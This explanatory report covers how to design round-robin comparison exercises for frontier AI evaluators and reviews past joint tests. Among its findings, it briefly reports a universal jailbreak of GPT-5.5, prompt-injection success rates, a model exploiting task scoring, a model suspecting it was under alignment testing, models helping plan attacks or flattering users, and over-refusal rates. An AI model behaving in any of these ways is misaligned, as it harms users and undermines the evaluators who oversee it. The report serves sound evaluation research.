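# Round-robin evaluation exercises for frontier AI: how to design them for developers, independent evaluators and governments

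## What a round robin is and what it would show about AI evaluators

In a round robin, several organisations measure the same item independently and then compare their results. Laboratories have run such exercises for more than a century. A laboratory that tests food, soil or blood may take part in several a year, and one seeking formal accreditation normally has to join a comparison of this kind. The results show the laboratory, and sometimes its customers, whether it gets the same answer as the others.

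Evaluators also test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. They test whether a model is good at hacking or biology, how often it does things nobody asked for, and whether its safeguards stop misuse. Developers use the results when they decide on a release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report of September 2026. But the methods are new, and according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), they generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. If two evaluators publish different figures for one model, a reader usually cannot tell whether the model varied by chance or the evaluators measure differently. A round robin could separate these explanations. The nearest precedents in AI are three joint tests by an international network of government institutes,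 examined in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

### A laboratory example

Suppose that twelve laboratories test drinking water for lead. A coordinator prepares a large batch of water with 10 micrograms of lead per litre, checks that the lead is evenly spread and that the water will not change in transit, and sends every laboratory a bottle. The laboratories do not know the correct figure, but they usually know that the bottle is a test, though coordinators occasionally disguise one as an ordinary customer's sample. Each laboratory analyses the water in its usual way and reports by a fixed date. The coordinator discloses the correct value only after that date, and tells each laboratory how far off it was. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets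 out this sequence, and also calls for the coordinator to offer advice to poor performers and review the round afterwards.

Eleven laboratories report between 9 and 11 micrograms, and the twelfth reports 14. The twelfth may have run the sample five times and got 14 each time, so its staff would have seen no sign of a problem. Perhaps it calibrated its instrument against a bad standard. Thompson and colleagues warn that a laboratory with no external reference can have a serious bias for a long time.

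Chemists who write standards dislike the phrase "round robin" because people have used it for exercises with quite different aims and designs, as *Let's call a PT scheme a PT scheme!* (2026), a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, explains. *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies* (Horwitz, 1994), published under the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), discouraged using the phrase even with a definition. IUPAC's glossary still lists it as a synonym for *ring test*, in which several laboratories analyse identical samples by a deadline. The loose usage does little harm as long as "proficiency test" is kept for a round robin whose purpose is to judge the participants against criteria set in advance.

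### Three purposes, and why to choose one first

Horwitz sorts the exercises by what they are for. The last column of the table adds an AI version of each.

| Purpose | What participants do | What comes out | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a method | All follow the same written protocol exactly | How precise the method is in different hands | Several evaluators run a new cyber benchmark from the same instructions |
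| Judging the participants | Each uses the method it prefers or normally uses | How far each participant is from a reference value | Several evaluators estimate, with their own tools, how well one model can hack |
| Assigning a value to an item | Selected experts use the least biased methods they have | A value for the item, with its uncertainty | A few experienced teams establish a score against which others can check themselves |

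He advises against pursuing more than one of these aims in a single study, because each needs its own statistical model and its own treatment of outliers. The instructions to participants also conflict, since testing a method requires everyone to follow it exactly, while testing how well participants normally work requires letting them use their usual methods. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026) lists the problems that arise when laboratories use a method study to judge themselves: the procedure is probably new to them, the statistics may assume that all participants are equally variable, and the study may even conclude that the procedure is inadequate. Studies that assign a value have a different problem when used this way, because participants repeat the measurement far more often than they would in routine work.

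Suppose six AI evaluators run a government institute's new cyber test exactly as written, and their results agree. That would suggest the instructions are clear, but it would be little evidence of how well the same six would do using their own tools with a week left before a model's release. If all participants in a proficiency test happen to use one method, the organiser can also treat the results as a check on that method, but cannot plan on this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, has the same rule for single evaluations: the purpose "shapes every decision that follows".

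A round robin tests evaluators by having several of them assess the same model. On a benchmark leaderboard, one evaluator instead puts many models through the same tasks and ranks them. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, works in this way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR keeps the tasks, the scoring and a small set of scaffolds the same within each batch of estimates. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act.) If METR's set-up lowers every model's score by the same few points, the ranking is still correct. The error does matter, however, when someone asks whether a model has reached an absolute level, such as the cyber skill at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards.

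### Offset and noise

A short equation describes what each participant reports:

result = true value + the evaluator's own offset + run-to-run noise

Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, give the formal version from the international standard on measurement precision:

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + L<sub>i</sub> + E<sub>ij</sub>

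Here Y<sub>ij</sub> is the result of run j by evaluator i, L<sub>i</sub> is that evaluator's offset and E<sub>ij</sub> is the noise. The offsets and noise average out to zero over many evaluators and runs. μ is the general mean, which equals the true value only if the evaluators have no error in common. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* distinguishes precision, which is how closely results agree with each other, from trueness, which is how closely their average agrees with an accepted reference value. Evaluators who all miss the same capability will get results that agree closely but are wrong.

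The standard deviation of the noise is the within-evaluator spread, σ<sub>r</sub>, and the standard deviation of the offsets is the between-evaluator spread, σ<sub>L</sub>. A single run from a randomly chosen evaluator includes both the noise and an offset, and their variances add: σ<sub>R</sub>² = σ<sub>L</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>².

Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of hacking tasks is 60%. One evaluator's scaffold handles long tasks poorly, which lowers the measured rate by 8 points, and its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. After ten runs, its average will be about 52%, with a standard error just under 1 point. After a hundred runs, the average will still be about 52%, but the standard error will be 0.3 points. The extra runs make the evaluator more certain of a wrong number, because they average out the noise but not the 8-point offset, which is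 present in every run. An evaluator that sees only its own results has nothing to compare them with.

Now suppose five evaluators with the same scatter each do ten runs and report averages of 52, 58, 60, 61 and 69. The variance of these averages is 37.5. Noise accounts for only 0.9 of that 37.5 (the within-evaluator variance of 9, divided by ten runs). The remaining 36.6 comes from the offsets, which gives a between-evaluator spread of about 6 points, twice the within-evaluator spread. A reader who saw only the first evaluator's "52, plus or minus 2" would greatly overestimate how precisely the figure is known.

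The estimate of 36.6 is rough. Its standard error with five evaluators is about 22 by the formula Takeshita and colleagues give, and unlimited runs per evaluator would reduce that only to about 21. Adding evaluators would reduce it much more. Horwitz puts the minimum for meaningful statistics at five laboratories and notes that IUPAC's guidelines call for eight.

Two examples cited by OpenAI suggest that offsets in AI evaluation can be large. In a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. In the other example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited the scoring. Two evaluators who treated those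 successes differently could each get a repeatable result, but their results would differ by a factor of about two. Both examples come from a single evaluator changing its own set-up, so they show how much choices of method can change a result, but not how much evaluators actually differ.

### Who would take part

Developers, independent organisations and governments all evaluate frontier AI. Developers have in-house teams that test their own models. Independent organisations include METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities. Governments have institutes, and the International Network, which dates from November 2024, includes nine countries and the European Union. The field outside the developers is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time staff work on outside safety evaluation, and one industry figure told NPR that there are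 a few dozen organisations worldwide, so eight participants would be a sizeable part of that field. Horwitz cautions that when a study covers all the existing specialists, its reliability figures may not hold for newcomers.

A developer, an independent evaluator and a government institute have already worked on one pilot, though it was not a round robin. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the independent institute AVERI and Singapore's government institute tested a Gemini model from Google DeepMind.

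A round robin also needs a coordinator to prepare the model, collect the results, calculate the deviations and write the report. Each participant has to produce its own result. In one of the joint tests, Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated test data, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models. Such work can be useful, but it doesn't produce a Kenyan measurement to compare with the others.

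Developers are hard to fit into a round robin. In the water example, the coordinator has no interest in how much lead anyone finds. A developer that joins a round robin on its own model supplies the item and measures it as a participant, and its release of the model may depend on the outcome. It will already have tested the model, so it will know more about the likely answer than the others do. It can also influence how the others measure. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation (the work of bringing out a model's best performance) and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible, because a weak set-up understates what a model can do. But evaluators who all follow the supplier's advice will tend to share the supplier's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The developer can also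 affect the results through how much time it gives evaluators. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reports, while the voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

It seems better to let developers take part in the exercise, but not coordinate it, than to exclude them. Excluding them would leave some of the most important measurements unchecked, because developers do extensive testing of their own and base release decisions partly on it. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against self-confirmation, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, lists replicating a developer's tests among the uses of outside assessment. Thompson and colleagues put a committee that includes participants, users of the data and a statistician in charge of a scheme, and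 an AI exercise could do the same.

### What the participants could measure

A score on fixed tasks is the easiest thing to compare in a round robin, and the closest to a laboratory measurement such as the amount of lead in water. Every evaluator gives the model the same questions, and a program or another model marks the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science largely confines its guide to tests of this kind. Evaluators can still get different scores if they use different prompts, settings or graders.

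Developers and governments often care more about the most a model can do, which is harder to establish. OpenAI points out that capability often depends on resources, so a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is only a lower bound. A round robin would therefore have to specify a budget before there could be a "true value". Errors are also lopsided, because any weakness in the set-up lowers a result, whereas an inflated result needs a particular cause, such as leaked answers or a model that cheats the scorer. If those causes are under control, the average of the participants' results is probably too low. UK AISI, the British institute, also makes best-case testing depend on the objective of the evaluation.

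A model's propensity, meaning how often it misbehaves, depends on the situations evaluators invent and on whether the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo, another outside evaluator, placed GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, but its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the comparison cases. Evaluators whose scenarios differ in how artificial they look could therefore get different rates from the same model. OpenAI, which describes the experiment, leaves open how outsiders should test propensity, and propensity would be a poor choice for a first exercise.

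The result of a safeguard test depends on who carries out the attack. Experts at the UK institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its protections on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and they built custom software to apply it. A team with less skill or less time might have reported that the safeguards held. A round robin should show which evaluators can find such weaknesses.

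The last candidate is a yes/no verdict on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Decisions depend on these verdicts, but they carry little information. With a threshold of 50, evaluators who measure 49 and 51 reach opposite verdicts, while evaluators who measure 51 and 90 reach the same one. ISO's precision standard and the protocol by Thompson and colleagues do not fit these verdicts, because both assume numerical results. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) adapts the approach to yes/no results, but an evaluator normally gives one verdict per model, so organisers would need several models or several thresholds to learn much. Asking evaluators to report the number behind each verdict as well would be more informative.

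Once the purpose and the quantity are clear, the organiser has five decisions left:

- how to keep the model the same for every participant while the testing lasts;
- how much of the method to prescribe;
- which reference value to compare the results with;
- who learns whose result, and when;
- how to calculate each evaluator's deviation and publish it.

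## What the joint tests of AI models have done and found

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the International Network ran three joint tests of AI models. In the summer of 2025, two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own tests on each other's models. The Network's institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and the developers hoped to find problems their own staff had missed. None of the exercises set out to judge the participants, but their reports contain figures on how far competent evaluators' results can differ, and in some cases explain why.

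### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the government institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that anyone can download and run. Their specialists met weekly, and each team recorded the prompts and settings it chose. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), used three public benchmarks. It acknowledged that these were probably too easy for current models, but this didn't matter much because its aim was to learn about the process of joint testing.

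All three institutes produced results on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so it also shows whether a model makes answers up.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result (% correct) | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
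| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and output logs, and read the transcripts and debugged the code together. They traced the gap to the token limit on the model's reasoning and to parsing, which is how the scoring program picks the final answer out of the text. If the limit cuts the model off before it answers, or the program looks for the answer in the wrong place, a correct solution counts as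 wrong. After the teams aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 and the range across the three institutes shrank to 1.6 points.

Singapore, like the water laboratory that reported 14 micrograms of lead, would not have found its fault by repeating the test. Comparing results revealed the fault, and the shared transcripts explained it. In a proficiency test, however, Singapore's result would have stayed at 89.9, because a government would have received that figure if Singapore had tested alone. Participants who meet weekly and repair each other's code learn a great deal, but their final agreement is little evidence of how well each of them works unaided. The Network did publish both of Singapore's figures, so outsiders can see the size of the original error.

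The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, so the gap between their scores was not caused by a bug. The highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times the stated uncertainty of either. The US team had put extra time into improving its prompts for this benchmark. It also used both step-by-step reasoning and more prescriptive instructions, while the UK used neither, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the 9.4 points. Which score is most accurate depends on the aim. The US figure is the closest of the three to the best the model can do, but it is too high as a measure of how the model does with plain instructions. The three institutes had not decided which of these they were measuring, and until someone does, no team's deviation from the correct score can be calculated.

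The third benchmark, MMMLU, covers fourteen languages. Only the US ran it, so there were no other results to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, though the US had written its examples of reasoning in English for every language.

After the pilot, the institutes discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also found it useful to report a range of scores across prompting strategies, because a single score doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

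### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand in detail.

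The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They translated all or some of these into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Staff at the institutes also marked the answers, with each institute covering the languages its staff knew.

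Human graders judged the two models' answers acceptable in 85.1% and 73.7% of cases on average. Vij and colleagues do not disclose which model is which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking.

These figures are hard to read as a comparison of institutes because each institute marked different languages. If Korean answers had scored badly, the cause could have been the model or strict marking by the Korean team. The French team reports that the model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright enforcement. The English marker thought the answer lacked enough detail to act on, and the French marker disagreed. In Korea, the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and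 other languages to real differences in content. Markers could still account for up to a fifth of the mismatches, which is a fair amount when results differ only slightly between languages.

#### How much the choice of marker matters

The automated judge disagreed with the human markers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

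Rates of disagreement make the judge look better than it was. Japan's institute published a full breakdown of its marks for 400 answers from each model on one of the datasets. People found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, and the judge caught only 41 of them. People found 30 from the second model, and the judge caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so every error raised the models' scores. An evaluator using only the judge would have reported that 90% of the first model's answers were acceptable, while one using people would have reported 80%.

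Japan's team noted that its human markers could see which model had answered and what the judge had decided. This may have led some of them to agree with the judge more often, in which case the true disagreement was larger than measured. The team recommended hiding both from markers in future.

#### The repeated tests

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, to see whether a slightly different inference environment (the software and hardware on which the model runs) affected the results. They used the same settings as Singapore. This small part of the exercise had the basic form of a round robin, because two institutes measured the same thing in each language.

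Japan reported that prompt-injection attacks (instructions hidden in or added to a prompt to override the model's rules) succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The joint findings reported that about 50% of answers in this category were acceptable in Japanese for at least one model. These figures don't match well, but Japan's came from automated scoring and the joint figure came from human marks on Singapore's run, so the mismatch is weak evidence about the environment. To isolate one cause of disagreement, an exercise has to hold the others fixed, including who or what scores the answers.

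Comparing two institutes' results also requires repeated runs, because with one run each they cannot tell a real difference from chance. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, judged the results consistent enough, and then used a single run per language for the findings.

The February exercise also had a cybersecurity strand. Adan and colleagues report that the UK led it and ran the tests, France contributed an internal benchmark, and Japan and South Korea translated tasks. They record no other institute running the tests. If none did, there were no other results to compare with the UK's.

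### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, which are models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands, one on data leaks and fraud and one on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

#### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore led this strand and ran the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained a hidden risk, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real data could leak.

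Depending on the language, the larger of the two agents was scored as safe in 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed the hidden-risk tasks if it could not operate the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in a failure of execution, so an evaluator with better-built tools might have reported a safer agent.

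Two models acted as judges this time. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter for Mandarin. They sometimes mistook a malicious task for a harmless one, or passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

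These rates are higher than in February, but Seah and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the models, tasks and languages had changed. Singapore had also changed the marking after criticism from the previous round, keeping the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet. Agent transcripts are probably harder to judge than single answers, but some of the increase may reflect human markers now forming their own judgments.

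Human markers also disagreed about whether some transcripts showed harm, and some marked difficult cases as "not applicable" more readily than others. Those cases did not count towards the disagreement rate. If each participant in a round robin can decide which cases to leave out, their rates will have different denominators.

France and South Korea ran their own variations. France tried another model and a simpler prompt for the judge. South Korea tested one of the agents at eleven temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. Seah and colleagues drew lessons about method from these variations but excluded them from the main safety findings.

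#### Cybersecurity

The cyber strand came closer to a round robin than anything else the Network did that year. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 mostly easier tasks). They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools. Repeating each task and using three institutes made it possible to estimate the spread within each evaluator's results and, very roughly, the spread between evaluators.

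The institutes used the baseline to make sure that their set-ups were consistent, and then each varied different settings. To find out which settings affect a score, they fitted a hierarchical statistical model that allows for some tasks being harder than others. It had terms for token limits, tools, prompts, temperature and the AI model, but none for the institute. So if, for example, Australia had raised the temperature and its scores had fallen by 3 points, the analysis would have attributed the whole drop to temperature, even if Australia's server had caused some of it. Adding a term for the institute would have required at least some overlap between institutes, which the baseline runs could supply.

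The findings are useful for anyone designing an exercise:

- **Attempts.** Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. For model E the number was 39. Two evaluators making one attempt each would therefore disagree about many individual tasks by chance alone. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Tokens.** Model E ran into the token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped. UK AISI cautions that this may not hold for more capable models, and its later finding of large gains between 10 and 100 million tokens suggests that the caution was right.
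- **Prompts and tools.** Changing the agent's prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. The tools overlapped a good deal, which may explain this.
- **Faulty environments.** The models met bugs in the virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by another route, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

The effect of temperature is uncertain because the sources conflict. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt model E's performance and did not affect model F's, while UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. The full report is probably correct, because it also explains the difference. Model F, unlike model E, ran with two further settings that exclude unlikely words, which would have dampened the effect of temperature. Since both models are anonymous, outsiders cannot repeat the test to check. The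 example also shows that a protocol which fixes only the temperature leaves participants free to vary other settings that have a similar effect.

### Who designed the tests and who ran the models

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published documents on all three Network exercises and recorded what each of the ten members did. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three, and the United States did so in the pilot. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them.

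The number of institutes running models grew from three in the pilot to four in February 2025 and six in July. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the absence of recorded runs. Kenya's part in the design grew from marking Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks, which Singapore ran on its own platform. It is unclear from the documents whether either country chose its role, and an institute may have done work that isn't in the reports.

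Adan and colleagues argue that a member has little independence if it contributes languages and tasks but cannot run the test or set the scoring. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. A round robin needs the direct access, but if each institute leads its own strand, the Network covers more ground and fewer institutes measure the same thing. Six institutes ran models in July 2025, yet the largest group with a common measurement was the three in the cyber strand. The pilot also had three, which is below Horwitz's minimum of five. Dividing up the work makes sense for testing many languages with few staff, but a round robin requires participants to duplicate each other's work on purpose.

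Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published by the Network up to October 2026, though the Network issued best-practice guidance in July 2026.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, then released them on the same day in August.

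*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports on Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared the results with those for its own four. Both companies tested the models through the public programming interface, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters around its models for the other but left the safeguards trained into the models in place. The results therefore describe the models more than the finished products, ChatGPT and Claude.

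Anthropic's largest test used an AI agent to hold about 1,000 simulated 32-turn conversations and 250 longer ones with each model. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations for behaviour such as helping with crime or flattering the user. Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning attacks. Every model except o3 was excessively agreeable to some degree. Anthropic's summary ranks o4-mini alongside o3, but its section on the simulated conversations places o4-mini among the weaker models, particularly on misuse.

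OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and that Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 protected a secret password perfectly. The Claude models resisted jailbreaking less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario the gap closed once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made up more answers.

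#### Why a swap of this kind yields no deviations

Six models went through the tests of two developers, which sounds like a round robin. But only Anthropic ran Anthropic's tests, and only OpenAI ran OpenAI's. Take one model, such as o3, and suppose for the sake of argument that both companies scored it on a scale of 0 to 100. By the equation from the previous section, the difference between the two scores is:

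Y<sub>A</sub> − Y<sub>O</sub> = (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>O</sub>) + (L<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>O</sub>) + noise

Here μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>O</sub> are the true values for o3 on Anthropic's test and on OpenAI's test, and L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>O</sub> are the two companies' offsets. A deviation should reveal the offsets. In a round robin, everyone measures the same quantity, so the first bracket is zero. In the swap, the first bracket is unknown, and extra runs cannot separate it from the second.

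Anthropic found that o3 refused reasonable requests more often than the other models did, in about 4% of Anthropic's extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI, by contrast, found that it was the Claude models that refused often. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic had asked for help with tasks such as security engineering, while OpenAI had asked factual questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up.

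The scores have other problems. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute values mean little because they depend on which of 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts the agent explored. For some of its test conversations, OpenAI took attacks that people had developed against particular models and replayed them word for word against the others, which may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic also ran the Claude models without extended reasoning in the simulated conversations, while OpenAI usually switched reasoning on and found that this setting could change how a model ranked. Both companies said they were not aiming for precise comparisons.

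A swap is still a good way to find problems, because outsiders try things that the developer did not think of. But the two companies would have needed to run at least one test in common to learn about the evaluators as well. For instance, OpenAI could have repeated one of Anthropic's tests on o3 and Opus 4 with the same settings to get two results for the same quantity. Anthropic has been releasing some of its test materials, which makes such a repeat easier. OpenAI thought that more standardised software for running tests would help future exchanges.

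### The exercises against the five design decisions

None of the exercises had a reference value for judging the evaluators. In February and July 2025, human marks served as a standard for the automated judges, but not for the institutes. The table leaves out the February cyber strand.

| Exercise | Keeping the model the same | How much of the method was fixed | Reference value | Who learned what | Deviations |
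|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One open model; no described check that all copies ran alike | Similar on GSM8K, deliberately different on SQuAD 2.0 | None | The three teams met weekly and shared code and logs | None; scores side by side, one of them corrected |
| Languages, February 2025 | Two open models; Japan and Australia reran tests in slightly different environments | Largely fixed by Singapore | None for institutes | Japan's markers saw the model's identity and the judge's verdict | Disagreement between judge and people, not between institutes |
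| Leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore ran the main tests, so little need to match copies | Largely fixed; France and South Korea added variations | None for institutes | Judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet | Disagreement between judges and people, not between institutes |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open models | Common baseline, then different settings at each institute | None for institutes | Institutes divided the analysis among themselves; models anonymous to readers | Main analysis estimated the effects of settings, not of institutes |
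| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025 | Public models with some filters relaxed; reasoning settings differed | Each company used its own tests | None | Companies exchanged results before publication | Impossible without a test in common |

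## The shared model: keeping the test item the same for everyone

The coordinator of the lead test checks that the water is homogeneous (the same in every bottle) and stable (unchanged until the last laboratory has measured it). Without these checks, a laboratory that measured accurately could appear to have made an error because its water was different.

The same confusion can arise with a model, so the equation for a participant's results needs another term:

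Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + M<sub>i</sub> + L<sub>i</sub> + E<sub>ij</sub>

M<sub>i</sub> is the score of the model copy that evaluator i reaches minus the score of the intended one. Extra runs cannot separate M<sub>i</sub> from the evaluator's own offset, L<sub>i</sub>, but this does little harm if the copies are nearly alike. Suppose the evaluators' offsets have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is 6.3. If the copies' scores also have a standard deviation of 6 points, the combined figure is 8.5, and half of the variance comes from differences between the copies.

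A model is easier to keep identical than a water sample because anyone can copy a computer file exactly. But a model's outputs depend on more than its weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training). They also depend on the program that runs the weights, the chip, the numerical precision, any text added around the user's prompt, the safety filters and the default settings. The test item is homogeneous if the weights and all of these are the same for every participant, and stable if they stay the same from the first run to the last.

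### How far copies of one model can differ

Many companies sell access to the same open models. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI tested several of these models through different providers, keeping everything else the same. The test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at the best of 15 providers and under 40% at the worst, according to the description of Epoch AI's chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Guessing would give 25%. Each score was an average of four runs, and Epoch AI considers that differences of around 6 points on this test could be due to chance, so chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points.

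The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers refused requests because too many were arriving. Others returned empty or half-finished answers, or cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. A few requests timed out after ten minutes. With a different model, gpt-oss, Amazon's service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high gave the same performance.

Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, whereas for the scores on its own benchmarking site it normally reruns a test until no errors are left. Part of the 40-point gap therefore reflects how reliably a provider returned answers, and an evaluator that kept retrying would have got a higher score from the same provider. Results also depend on how the evaluator reaches the provider. Fireworks scored around 80% through its own API, but returned rate-limit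 errors and empty answers when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

Running the model in-house avoids these failures but brings others. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on one type of chip, with the same weights, prompts and precision, at temperature zero. They changed only the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text. One small reasoning model scored as follows on GSM8K, the school maths test from the Network's pilot:

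| Inference engine | GSM8K score (% correct) |
|---|---|
| transformers (the reference) | 78.5 |
| vLLM | 78.3 |
| SGLang | 78.2 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 |

Each figure is an average over twelve random seeds, but the seed made no difference for this model and test. A participant using Ollama would have scored 61.9 with every seed.

Pape and colleagues traced the two low scores to hidden defaults. Both engines inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, although the researchers had already formatted it. Removing the marker raised LMDeploy's score by 4.7 points, nearly the whole gap. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words, which interferes with step-by-step arithmetic. Turning it off raised Ollama's score by 11.7 points.

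Most of the other models and tests showed smaller gaps, and correcting the defaults does not remove them all. On GPQA, turning off one standard speed-up moved the same model's score by 3.5 points in Ollama and by half a point in the opposite direction in llama.cpp. In safeguard tests, the model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points when only the engine changed. The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters, so frontier models may be either more or less sensitive to the engine and its settings.

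### Why the same request can get different answers

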